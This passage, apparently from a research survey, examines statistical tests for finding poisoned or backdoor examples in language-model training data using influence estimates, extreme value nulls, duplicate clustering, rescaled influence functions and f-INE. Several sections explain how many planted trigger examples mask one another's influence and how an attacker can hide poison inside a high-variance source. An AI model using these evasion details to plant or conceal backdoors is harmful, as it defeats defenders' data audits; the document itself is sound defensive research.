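The tails above come from influence estimates, whose errors may be largest for the top examples. Some retraining experiments support the rankings as a whole. Chen and colleagues retrained the Pythia models while ignoring the highest-scoring texts, up to about 10% of those they had analysed. The induction head formed later or more weakly, whereas ignoring the same number of random texts had little effect. But they ignored tens of thousands of texts at a time, so the experiment does not show that the very largest scores are accurate.

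Chen and colleagues also showed that a heavy tail does not make a model dependent on a few examples. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the top texts, and one still strengthened noticeably when 95% of the texts were ignored while it was forming. Grosse and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the size of their scores. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none of the eight queries had a score above 1, which is far too low for any single text to account for a whole completion.

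Researchers have directly measured the influence of individual examples only on a much smaller scale. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models trained with and without each example to estimate that example's largest influence on any validation text. A test for poison instead needs the largest influence that any training example has on one given output.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For every pair of records, they measured the influence of one on the other by comparing the average loss on the second between models trained with and without the first. For a record with no near-duplicates in the data, the most influential training record had on average 9.1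 times the influence of the second most influential.

The ratios that Meeus and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of only 1.1, so most were close to 9. A heavy tail alone would not produce this clustering. A power law with α = 1.12 has the same average ratio, but half of its ratios would be below 1.9 and a few would be very large. The measured ratios were high because the target was itself a training record, and a model learns most about a text from that text. For targets with four near-duplicates in the data, the average ratio fell to 1.3.

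A defender who uses a training text as the target should expect that text to have by far the most influence on the model's prediction of it, and should leave it out of both the search and the null distribution. Otherwise, almost every unique text in a clean dataset could appear to have excessive influence on its own prediction.

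## When training examples are not independent or alike

The null distributions so far have mostly treated influence values as N independent draws from a single distribution. But real training data contain copies, combine very different sources and change over time, and every influence value depends on the same fitted model. Some of these problems make the null too high, so poisoned examples look ordinary, while others make it too low, so clean examples look suspicious. Konrad and Kuschnig describe their test as deliberately conservative because it limits false alarms but misses some excessive influence, though this description is accurate only when the test's assumptions hold.

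### Copies and the extremal index

If a dataset contains ten copies of each of 1,000 distinct texts, N is 10,000, but the largest score is the largest of only 1,000 independent values. The extremal index θ measures the effect of this dependence on the maximum. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for independent values. If a single value stays below a high level x with probability F(x), the maximum of N dependent values stays below x with probability about F(x)^(θN), so θN is the effective number of independent values. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain that 1/θ is usually the average size of a cluster of extreme values. In one of their examples, each value is the largest of three consecutive random draws, so large values tend to come in threes and θ is 1/3. In the dataset with ten copies of each text, θ is 0.1.

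A defender can correct a null distribution for copies by raising its distribution function to the power θ. If every example appears ten times, θ is 0.1. For a Gumbel distribution with scale b, the correction adds b ln θ to the location, so ten copies of everything lower it by b ln 10, or about 2.3b. For a Fréchet distribution with shape α, the correction multiplies the scale by θ^(1/α), which for ten copies is 0.63 when α = 5 and 0.32 when α = 2. *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová, 2024) gives the same Gumbel shift, but its printed exponent for the Fréchet case does not fit its own definition of the shape parameter.

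Suppose the 1,000 distinct texts have exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, and the highest score is 10. The correct null has a location of ln 1,000 = 6.9, which gives a p-value of 0.044. A defender who counts all 10,000 copies as independent uses a location of 9.2 and gets a p-value of 0.36. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum* (2015), a study of peak loads, notes that assuming independence only overestimates the load. An engineer can tolerate that error, but here it causes the defender to miss poisoned data.

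The error changes direction when the defender tests sets of examples. The ten highest scores in this dataset come from ten copies of the same text, so their sum is ten times one random maximum and varies far more than the sum of ten different scores would. The table shows how often a test that ignores the copies would flag clean data, if maximal influence is proportional to the sum of the k highest scores.

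| Set size k | Clean datasets flagged at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 16% |

These rates are calculated for exponential scores and do not come from a published experiment. The same unrecognized copies can therefore hide a poisoned text from a test of single examples and cause a false alarm in a test of ten examples.

The choice of set size matters because near-duplicates can mask one another's influence, as described earlier. Across 1,000 fine-tuned language models, Meeus and colleagues found that a unique record's influence on the model's loss on that same record averaged 1.41. The average was only 0.50 for records with four near-duplicates, even though the models reproduced those records' answers much more closely. The influence is lower because leaving out one example removes only its unique information, as *Integrated Influence* (2025) notes.

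### Keeping copies together

The simplest fix is to remove duplicates before training, which also reduces an attacker's repeated text to a single copy. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, reports that removing duplicates shrank a web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If the number of copies were unrelated to a text's score, θ in the original collection would be about 0.25, and ignoring the copies would place a Gumbel null distribution 1.4b too high.

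If the model has already trained on the copies, the defender should delete all copies of a text together and count them as one candidate. The candidates are then unequal, because a text with 1,000 copies can have far more influence than a text with one. The defender therefore needs a separate null distribution for each range of copy counts, which leaves fewer examples to fit each distribution.

Copies also distort block maxima. If the defender sets aside only one copy of the top text, the others stay in the blocks and inflate the null, as surplus planted examples do. Putting all copies of a text in the same block means they affect only one maximum. But if every text has ten copies, a block of 1,000 examples contains only 100 distinct texts, so the distribution of its maximum may be further from the limiting one. A text with more copies than a block can hold, such as a licence notice, needs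 separate treatment.

Duplication can also differ between parts of a corpus. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports that removing duplicates improved models in some languages much more than in others. Its pipeline keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates, records the cluster's size, and later repeats some documents based on that size. A defender should therefore estimate θ separately for each language, using the final training data. The problem is worse when a corpus grows only by adding copies of a fixed stock of texts, because its maximum then stops growing. Herrmann and colleagues show that the limit can then be any continuous distribution, so extreme value theory does not determine the null distribution.

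### Texts that share a meaning

Removing copies still leaves texts that resemble one another. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that otherwise different documents can share web templates, copyright notices, quotations and code.

Two texts can also affect a model in similar ways without sharing any wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English texts with those of their Chinese, French and German translations. In weaker models, the gradients mainly reflected surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a text and its translation had clearly more similar gradients than two unrelated texts. Two documents can therefore be separate examples for a small model but near-copies for a large one, so a θ estimated with the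 small model may be too high for the large one.

Kazdan and colleagues also give a formula for the effective number of examples. If n texts express K equally common meanings, and ρ is the average similarity between the gradients of texts with the same meaning, the effective number is

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

For a million texts, 100,000 meanings and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives about 167,000. But it describes the average gradient, and this result shouldn't be used as θN in a test of the maximum, because correlated values can still have independent extremes. Buriticá and colleagues consider a sequence in which each value equals φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. With φ = 0.8, the extremal index of the absolute values is 1 if the noise is normal, 0.67 if it follows Student's t distribution with α = 5, and 0.36 if α = 2. The same correlation produces more clustering when the tail is heavier,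 so related texts may matter a lot for the heavy-tailed scores that researchers have measured in language models.

A more direct way to estimate θ is to choose a high threshold, group the texts that exceed it, and divide the number of groups by the number of texts. If 200 texts exceed the threshold and fall into 50 groups, the estimate is 0.25, the reciprocal of the average group size. In a time series, extremes that occur close together form a group. Training texts have no natural order, so the defender has to group them by wording, meaning or source, and the estimate depends on that choice. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) constructs processes in which θ is not the reciprocal of the average group size, although these are unusual.

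Estimating θ from a small sample of the corpus would miss most of the duplication. If a text has ten copies, a 1% sample that contains one of them will contain only 0.09 others on average. Kazdan and colleagues found a related effect in 192 million web documents from which exact and near copies had already been removed. The similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose at a predictable rate as they examined larger subsets, then much faster above 10 million documents. A null based on a sample that looks free of duplicates can therefore be too high for the whole corpus.

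### One fitted model behind every score

Even unrelated texts get their scores from the same fitted model. In a gradient-based estimate, for example, the size of the query's gradient multiplies every score. If the training procedure treats all examples alike, the scores are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the examples does not change the scores' joint distribution, but the scores can still depend on one another. By a theorem of de Finetti, any infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by first drawing a random quantity V that all the values share, then drawing the values independently given V.

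Berman (1962), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Term in Sequences of Dependent Random Variables*, derived the limiting distribution of the maximum of such a sequence, which Herrmann and colleagues summarize as a mixture of extreme value distributions of the same type. If V multiplies scores that have a power-law tail, the probability that the rescaled maximum is at most y is the average of exp(−V^α × y^(−α)) over the distribution of V.

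A defender who fits block maxima from one trained model does not see this mixture, because V is the same in every block. The fit gives only the distribution conditional on that model's value of V. Suppose α = 5 and V is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The table gives thresholds as multiples of the typical maximum when V = 1.

| Null | 5% threshold | Clean models flagged if V = 1 | Clean models flagged if V = 2 |
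|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a model with V = 1 | 1.8 | 5% | 81% |
| Fitted to a model with V = 2 | 3.6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Mixture over both | 3.2 | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The conditional null is better for a search within one model. If V = 1 and a planted text scores 2.5, its p-value is 0.01 under the conditional null and 0.14 under the mixture. The conditional null is misleading when a defender applies it to another model, as the 81% in the first row shows. Dividing each model's scores by that model's median removes a shared factor like V, but not a difference in the shape of the tail. How much models trained on the same data differ is a separate question about training randomness.

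Corollary 3 of Konrad and Kuschnig is a conditional result of this kind. It holds fixed the features of the remaining examples, and therefore the denominator of the influence formula, and shows that influence has the same type of extreme value limit as the numerator. A defender with one dataset therefore does not need to know how the denominator would vary across datasets. But the corollary does not fix the fitted coefficients, and the neural-network version would require fixing the trained weights. Conditional on those weights, the training examples are no longer independent, because the weights were fitted to all of them together.

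In a simple regression, this dependence hardly matters. Least squares forces the products xr to sum to zero, so the average correlation between two of them is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 examples. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the correlations are not guaranteed to be this small. The defender could instead fit the null to fresh texts from the same population, whose scores are independent given the weights. But a model usually predicts its training texts better than fresh ones, so the fresh texts tend to have larger gradients. The resulting null would be too high, and the test would lose power.

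### Labels that the model has already learned

Theorem 1 of Konrad and Kuschnig requires features and residuals to be independent. Fitting a model itself creates some dependence, because an example with high leverage pulls the fit towards its label. Its residual is 1 − h times its distance from the line fitted without it, where h is its leverage. In the four-point example, (4, 8) lies 4 units from the line through the other three points but only 1.87 from the line fitted to all four.

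Poisoned data can be an extreme case of this. In the earlier example of a trigger feature and a ridge penalty of 1, n planted examples produce a coefficient of n/(n + 1), and each has a residual of 1/(n + 1).

| Planted examples n | Coefficient | Residual of each | Influence of one | Influence of all n | Sum of the n influence function estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
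| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The better the model learns the backdoor, the less influence each planted example appears to have. Testing the planted examples as a group does not help if the defender uses the standard group estimate, which adds up the individual estimates. With 100 planted examples, that sum is about a hundredth of the group's true influence. A harmless example with a rare feature of its own would score far higher than any single planted example.

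In linear regression, the defender can undo the effect for a single example by dividing its residual by 1 − h. For a neural network, the usual remedy is cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and calculates each part's residuals with a model trained on the other parts. This takes several training runs, and it works only if related poisoned examples are in the same part. With ten randomly chosen parts, about 90 of the 100 planted examples would remain in each training set, and the held-out ones would still have residuals of about 0.01. If all 100 were in the same part, their residuals would be 1. The defender does not know which examples are related, so grouping by website or contributor is probably the best available guess.

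Another option is to use scores from early in training, before the model has learned the poison. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several saved stages of training, weights each product by the learning rate, and adds up the results. Early scores may contain a signal that has vanished by the end of training. The null distribution then has to come from the same stages, since the scores of clean examples also change during training.

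Dependence can also make the null too low. If the spread of the residuals grows in proportion to the feature, the tail index of the products is half that of the feature, as in the earlier example of income and education. Estimating α directly from the products xr, rather than assuming it equals the smaller of the two separate indices, corrects this. The method works however the feature and residual depend on each other, as long as the products of different examples are independent of one another. It is less precise, because only the largest products can be used to estimate the tail. An estimate from the top 50 has a standard error of about 14%.

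### Groups with different spreads

A corpus might contain 9,900 English texts whose scores are exponential with mean 1, and 100 texts in a rarer language whose scores are exponential with mean 3. The average score is 1.02, so a defender who ignores the language difference would fit a single exponential distribution with that mean. The table compares this null distribution with two alternatives.

| Null | Threshold for English | Threshold for the rarer language | Clean datasets flagged |
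|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential distribution for all texts | 12.4 | 12.4 | 80% |
| Correct distribution of the pooled maximum | 22.7 | 22.7 | 5% |
| Separate nulls, each at 2.5% | 12.9 | 24.8 | 5% |

With the first null, 98% of the texts above the threshold would be in the rarer language, although it makes up only 1% of the corpus. Removing the flagged texts would delete legitimate data that is already scarce. The second null has the right false alarm rate but would miss almost any poison in English, because a few texts in the rarer language determine the threshold. An English text with a score of 15 has a p-value of 0.49 under the pooled null and 0.003 under the null for English alone.

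Pooled block maxima would do better than the single exponential fit because they depend directly on the upper tail. With ten blocks of 1,000 texts, and about ten texts per block in the rarer language, a test using a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and variance as the block maxima would flag about 8.5% of clean datasets. This figure ignores the error from having only ten maxima.

Pooling groups that differ can also produce a heavy tail, even when no single group has one. Suppose scores within each source are exponential, but their decay rate varies between sources following a gamma distribution with shape α and scale 1. The probability that a pooled score exceeds x is then (1 + x)^(−α), a power law. For α = 2, the top score would have to be about 4.4 times the typical maximum to stand out in a pooled test, but only 1.4 times in a test within a single source of 1,000 texts. Some of the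 heavy tails measured in language models could arise this way, and a defender who could identify the sources would have much more statistical power.

Even a small heavy-tailed group determines the pooled maximum once the dataset is large enough. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) shows that if a fixed share of the data has a power-law tail and the rest has a light one, the maximum has a Fréchet limit, however small that share is. Suppose 0.1% of a million scores follow a power law with α = 2 and the rest are exponential. The typical maximum is 32 in the small group and 14 in the large one. In a block of 10,000 scores, the typical maxima are 3 and 9, so the small group supplies only about one block maximum in ten. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the block maxima could easily miss the tail that produces the largest scores in the full dataset.

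Using a separate null for each group has drawbacks. Two groups require only a slightly stricter threshold, as the table shows, but 1,000 groups would require a p-value below about 0.00005 in each. Small groups also give poor estimates of α, with a standard error of about 20% for 25 extreme scores. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) describes a compromise, estimating the index in each sample and combining the estimates. Ten groups with 25 extreme scores each would give a standard error of about 6%, and each group could keep its own scale.

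That compromise assumes that all the groups have the same tail index. If most have α = 5 and one has α = 2, using 5 for all would raise the false alarm rate in that one group from 5% to 26%. *EVIboost for the Estimation of Extreme Value Index under Heterogeneous Extremes* (2022) allows the index to differ between individual observations. This is risky when the data may be poisoned, because a few planted extremes could make the model fit a heavy tail to texts of that kind, and the extremes would then look natural.

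An attacker can also exploit the choice of groups. Poison placed in a source with a wide spread of scores must exceed a higher threshold to be flagged. If the attacker controls an entire website and the defender fits a null to that website alone, the poison's own scores define what counts as normal. Comparing each group's fitted scale and index with those of similar groups would help detect this.

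### Overlapping candidate sets

A thousand examples form 499,500 pairs, and each example belongs to 999 of them. One very large score therefore produces a cluster of influential pairs, much as copying a text produces a cluster of high scores. A defender who treated the pairs as independent would set the threshold too high. For exponential scores, the nominal 5% threshold for the largest pair sum would be 19.1 instead of 17.4, and the actual false alarm rate would be 1.3%.

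Konrad and Kuschnig say their theory could be generalized to handle dependence across sets, but they do not do this. In linear regression, the earlier remedy of simulating the k largest products avoids the problem. That remedy may fail in a neural network, where the influence of a set may be far from the sum of its members' scores. A defender could instead test a fixed list of non-overlapping sets, such as all texts from each website. This also reduces the number of candidates from millions of combinations to perhaps a few thousand. The test is weaker against an attacker who spreads the poison across many websites, because each set then contains only a small part of it.

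### Data that change over time

Older data are useful for estimating a null because a defender may have a copy from before the attacker had access. But if newer texts have more widely spread scores, the old null is too low. Suppose the old and new datasets each contain 10,000 texts with exponential scores. If the average score has risen by 20%, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on the old data would flag 32% of clean new datasets.

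Rescaling the new scores so that their median matches the old one would correct this, and a handful of poisoned texts can barely move the median. But rescaling cannot correct a change in the tail index. A defender could instead fit a separate null to each period, though the fit would be less precise, as it is for any other small group. The amount of clustering can also change. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) studies this problem and cites earlier work that estimated the extremal index separately for different months. A defender could do the same for successive crawls of the web.

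The test's false positive rate also depends on how the defender forms blocks. Suppose scores have a mean of 1 in the first half of a dataset of 10,000 and a mean of 2 in the second half. If the defender splits the data into ten blocks in chronological order, the maxima from the two halves will be very different. A single Gumbel distribution matched to the mean and variance of all ten maxima would be much too wide, and a nominal 5% test would flag only 0.8% of clean datasets. Filling the blocks at random would put scores from both halves in each block and give nearly the right null distribution, but it would also scatter copies of the same text across blocks. The defender can address both problems by grouping related texts and then assigning whole groups to blocks at random.

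## Training randomness and errors in influence estimates

The reliability of a null distribution for the largest influence depends on the accuracy of the influence values it is based on. These values are exact in linear regression, but for a neural network the defender usually has only estimates from a single training run. The estimates can be inaccurate for that run, and even accurate ones can be wrong for a model retrained on the same data, because training is random.

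### Examples that a model fits almost exactly

Influence functions make their largest errors on examples that pull the fit strongly towards themselves. Take a linear model, and let the output of interest be its prediction for one of its own training examples, which has residual r and leverage h. A model fitted without this example would miss its label by r/(1 − h), the left-out residual. Deleting the example therefore moves the prediction by

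r/(1 − h) − r = hr/(1 − h)

In least-squares regression, removing a training example with residual r and leverage h changes the model's prediction for that example by hr/(1 − h). The influence function omits the division by 1 − h and estimates the change as hr. If r = 0.05 and h = 0.95, the example's residual after removal is 1 and the true influence is 0.95, but the estimate is 0.0475, twenty times too small.

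This error can also change which example ranks highest. For an example with leverage h and left-out residual e, the true influence is h·e and the estimate is h(1 − h)·e. With e fixed, the true influence rises with h, but the estimate peaks at h = 0.5 and then falls towards zero. All three examples below have e = 1.

| Leverage | Residual | True influence | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
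| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A search for the maximum would pick the example with a leverage of 0.5. The example with a leverage of 0.95 would look no more influential than the one with 0.05, although its true influence is 19 times larger. Fitting the null distribution to the same estimates would keep the false alarm rate about right, but the test would still miss the example with a leverage of 0.95.

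High leverage is rare when a model has few parameters. In ordinary least squares, the leverages sum to the number of fitted coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01 and influence estimates typically have an error of 1%. With 900 coefficients, the average leverage is 0.9 and the estimates are typically about ten times too small. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their gradient-based scores also shrink for examples with low loss.

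### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor for a wider class of models. They replace the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, which the standard influence function uses, with the curvature of the loss without the deleted example. Their estimate takes one step of Newton's method from the fitted parameters, which approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic and moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The step is exact when the remaining loss is quadratic, as in least squares. For logistic regression, this amounts to dividing the influence function by 1 − h, where h is a leverage adapted to that model. The estimate for a set is the sum of its members' rescaled estimates, so a defender can still find the top set by ranking single examples.

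On each of six datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a logistic regression to separate two classes, using word counts for the emails and features from pretrained networks for the rest.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural and artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 |
| DogFish | Photos of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 |
| Enron | Spam and ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 |
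| CatDog | Photos of cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| AutoTruck | Photos of cars and trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 |

On every dataset except IMDB, they deleted sets containing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, refitted the model and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in almost every case, with some larger errors on ESC-50, while the standard estimates were usually too small. On CatDog, the standard estimates also ranked the sets incorrectly, although researchers commonly assume that influence functions get the ranking right even when they underestimate effects.

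On IMDB, the standard estimates were accurate when training examples far outnumbered features and got worse as the training set shrank. A strong ridge penalty on DogFish also brought the two methods' estimates closer together, because it lowers the leverages.

Some of the sets deleted in these experiments were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and others were drawn from the examples with the most extreme standard influence estimates. Selecting by those estimates tends to leave out examples like the one with h = 0.95 above. None of the experiments included a search for the most influential set, so the standard method could do even worse on that set than these results suggest.

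In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins imitated a simple attack by adding a random test image of a car or truck to the training data with the wrong label. They estimated how much removing it would change the model's score for that same image. The rescaled estimates were again close to the actual change, and the standard ones were too small. This is good evidence that the rescaled estimates are accurate, but weaker evidence that they can detect poisoned data, because Rubinstein and Hopkins knew which image they had planted and did not rank it against the clean ones. They do not expect rescaling to be a secure general defence.

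Rescaling also does little against masking. For the two copies of (4, 8), it raises the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.32, when the true value is 0.70. In the example with 100 planted triggers, it raises the group's estimate from 0.0098 to 0.0099, when the true value is 0.99. The correction is so small there because each planted example has a leverage of only about 0.01.

The accuracy theorem in the same paper excludes such groups. It assumes that the loss is convex, that no single example has too large a gradient or leverage, and that different examples pull the model in mostly different directions. Let h be the highest leverage in the data, let C be 1/(1 − h), and let δ be the largest overlap between the pulls of two examples. The theorem covers sets of up to 1/(2δC) examples, with an error bound that grows with the square of the set's size. Each copy of (4, 8) has a leverage of 16/46, so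 δ is 0.35, C is 1.53 and the limit is 0.94, less than one example. But with independent random features, the theorem guarantees good relative accuracy for sets much smaller than N/√d, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of features. For 10,000 examples and 2,000 features, N/√d is about 220.

The theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and a single Newton step for the whole set, not the gap to a refitted model. For convex losses whose curvature changes slowly, a Newton step usually comes close to the refitted model. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a Newton step can go in the wrong direction, and retraining can end at a different minimum.

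Direct comparisons with retrained neural networks show much weaker agreement. In the experiment with 2,550 training runs of a small language model, *LoRIF* reports average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 between the measured influence of single sequences and the estimates of two methods. The 50 deleted sequences were chosen at random, so these correlations provide little evidence about the very top of the ranking. In a separate experiment, deleting the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 sequences for each of ten target texts raised the model's perplexity on the target, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.9 on average. Deleting the 128 lowest-ranked sequences lowered it by less than 0.1. The top of the ranking therefore contained influential sequences, but the experiment cannot show which of the 128 mattered.

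### Influence that changes from run to run

Influence estimates disagree with retraining partly because retraining is noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that deleting one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models so slightly that detecting the shift takes many runs. A low correlation with a few retrained models is therefore weak evidence against an influence estimate.

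Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the size of this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, using several random seeds for each subset, and divided the variance in model output between seeds by the variance between subsets. The median ratio was 0.19 for a BERT model that classifies question–sentence pairs, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where the choice of seed changed the output more than the choice of training data did.

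The ratio is far worse for one example than for a large subset. Suppose that the CIFAR-10 subsets each contained half of 50,000 examples and that individual influences added up. The average squared influence of one example would then be 1/12,500 of the variance between subsets. Detecting a typical influence at two standard errors would take about 340,000 runs with the example and as many without it. An example with 100 times the typical influence would need only about 34 of each. Retraining can therefore confirm a real outlier, but it would take far too many runs to measure the ordinary examples that a null distribution has to describe.

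A ranking of training examples by influence may not apply to another training run, even if it is accurate for the first. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and synthetic arithmetic. They estimated how each 512-token block of training text affected performance on held-out arithmetic problems. Within windows of 100 training steps, the estimates for their larger model predicted the results of retraining from the same checkpoint, with median rank correlations of 0.86 or more. But when they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

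The good results also applied only to short windows. Over a full run of the smaller model, numerical overflow made nearly half of the scores unusable. Scores from a version that prevented the overflow had a correlation of only about 0.2 with retraining.

A ranking specific to one training run is appropriate for explaining why a particular deployed model misbehaves, but it may be useless for deciding which data to delete before training again. Attackers want their poison to work with any random seed, so its influence may be more repeatable than that of an ordinary block of text, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

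### How f-INE defines influence

Panda and colleagues define influence with a test in which someone sees the chosen output of one model and has to guess whether its training data included a set S. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential S is.

An average change would not capture how an effect varies between training runs. In one of their examples, deleting one training example raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same, but only the first is visible in a typical run. A backdoor that the model learns in only some runs would resemble the second.

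The full answer is a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest achievable rate of missed detections for each false alarm rate. To get a single number, Panda and colleagues compare the curve with that of two normal distributions, one centred on 0 and the other on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a guesser has a false alarm rate a and a miss rate b, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the guesser detects the difference 26% of the time if μ is 1, 64% if μ is 2 and 91% if μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

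The normal curve is a natural choice because training consists of many small steps. The best possible guesser adds up the log-likelihood ratios from each step. By the central limit theorem, this sum of many small contributions is approximately normal, both with S and without it. Steps with individual scores μ₁, μ₂, … have a combined score of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), so 400 steps with a score of 0.1 each give a total of 2. For a real training process, this total is an upper limit on the score.

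The argument requires that no single training step dominate, which is plausible when a model trains on the same examples for many epochs (complete passes through the data). Large language models often train on each document only once in pretraining. This concentrates the document's direct effect in one step, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a normal curve.

### Estimating μ from one run

Retraining hundreds of times for every candidate set would be too expensive, so the f-INE algorithm replaces separate runs with successive checkpoints:

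1. Train a model on the full dataset and save checkpoints along the way.
2. At each checkpoint, compare the gradient of the target with the average gradient of a random batch that includes S, and then with that of a batch without S.
3. Subtract a reference value from both results, computed in the same way on a second model with a different random start. This removes trends that the two models share.
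4. Collect the values with S in one sample and those without S in another. For each possible threshold between them, compute the two error rates and convert them into μ.
5. Report the μ with the largest absolute value.

The algorithm measures the influence of S on models already trained on it. It never trains a model without S, so its estimate may differ from the effect of deleting S and retraining.

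However, it is much more stable than competing methods. The table comes from the conference poster by Panda and colleagues. Its two score columns come from the experiment described earlier, which changed the order of two images of the same digit. TracIn sums gradient products over checkpoints, and TRAK uses randomly compressed gradients.

| Method | Score when early | Score when late | Drop | Consistency between seeds |
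|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 8.65 | 3.42 | 60% | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 61% | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 42% | 0.736 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 12% | 0.938 |

Consistency here is the number of examples that two runs both select as influential, divided by the number that at least one of them selects. If both runs select the same number of examples, a consistency of 0.564 means that about 72% of the examples each run selects are shared, and 0.938 means that about 97% are.

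Stable scores are useful only if they are also accurate. Panda and colleagues checked accuracy by giving 20% of the MNIST digit images wrong labels and ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. A wrong label is hard to predict from other examples, so mislabelled images should rank near the top. On average, f-INE found 3.83% more of them than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK, but only 0.05% more than TracIn. Results on the CIFAR-10 photos were similar, with f-INE again performing about as well as TracIn. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model on poisoned data, f-INE also ranked the planted instructions higher than a rival method did.

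TracIn was the least consistent method across seeds, yet it found mislabelled digits as well as f-INE did, so consistency mattered little in this test. This task also differs greatly from finding a handful of poisoned examples. When a fifth of the data is bad, a list of the top 20% can be almost entirely correct. If only ten of 50,000 examples were bad, nearly all of the 10,000 examples on that list would be harmless.

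### Why μ is not yet a test

A defender might read a μ of 1.3 as clear evidence of influence, but f-INE can produce such scores by chance for three reasons.

Successive checkpoints are related because a model changes only gradually, so 100 checkpoints contain less information than 100 separate runs. If the correlation between neighbouring values were 0.8 and faded geometrically with distance, an average over 100 checkpoints would be only as precise as one over 11 independent values. All the checkpoints also share one random start and one data order, so they can't be used to measure how much a different seed would have changed the result. The second model in step 3 adds only one more seed.

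The score is a maximum over thresholds, so even if S has no effect, some threshold will separate the two samples by luck. If each sample has 100 independent values, then in about 6% of cases the six highest or six lowest of the 200 values all come from the same sample, which is enough for a μ of at least 0.77 in one direction or the other. At the most extreme thresholds, an observed error rate can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the formula infinite. The software presumably excludes or adjusts those cases, but the published algorithm does not include a rule for them.

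A search covers many examples, so a harmless one can score high by chance. Panda and colleagues describe no correction for this. Among 10,000 harmless examples with independent scores, there is about a 50% chance that, for at least one, the 15 most extreme values at one end all come from the same sample. That example would have a μ of at least 1.29.

These chance levels are rough calculations, not results from the paper. They matter a great deal to a defender who wants to set a threshold, but less for ranking examples, which is how Panda and colleagues use μ, because every example's score is inflated in a similar way.

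### Two different null hypotheses

Correcting these problems would still leave f-INE with a different question from the one that Konrad and Kuschnig ask.

| | Extreme value test | f-INE |
|---|---|---|
| What varies under the null | The sample of clean data | The seed, data order and similar choices |
| What stays fixed | The fitting procedure | The training data |
| Question | Is the largest influence too large for clean data? | Would deleting these examples matter beyond run-to-run noise? |

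Suppose that an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the most influential example changes its average by 0.05. With 200 runs including the example and 200 without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, so the influence is five standard errors from zero and clearly real. But if the largest influence in clean datasets of this size follows a Gumbel distribution with location 0.06 and scale 0.01, the example's p-value as a maximum is 0.93, which makes its influence ordinary for the largest in a clean dataset. Its μ is only 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so one could rarely tell from a single retrained model that the example was missing.

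The defender can also make the opposite mistake if they measure each of 1,000 examples with only one pair of runs. The noise in each difference then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the largest difference would typically be about 0.44 even if no example had any influence. Under the same Gumbel distribution, a measured influence of 0.3 would look impossibly large, although it could easily be noise.

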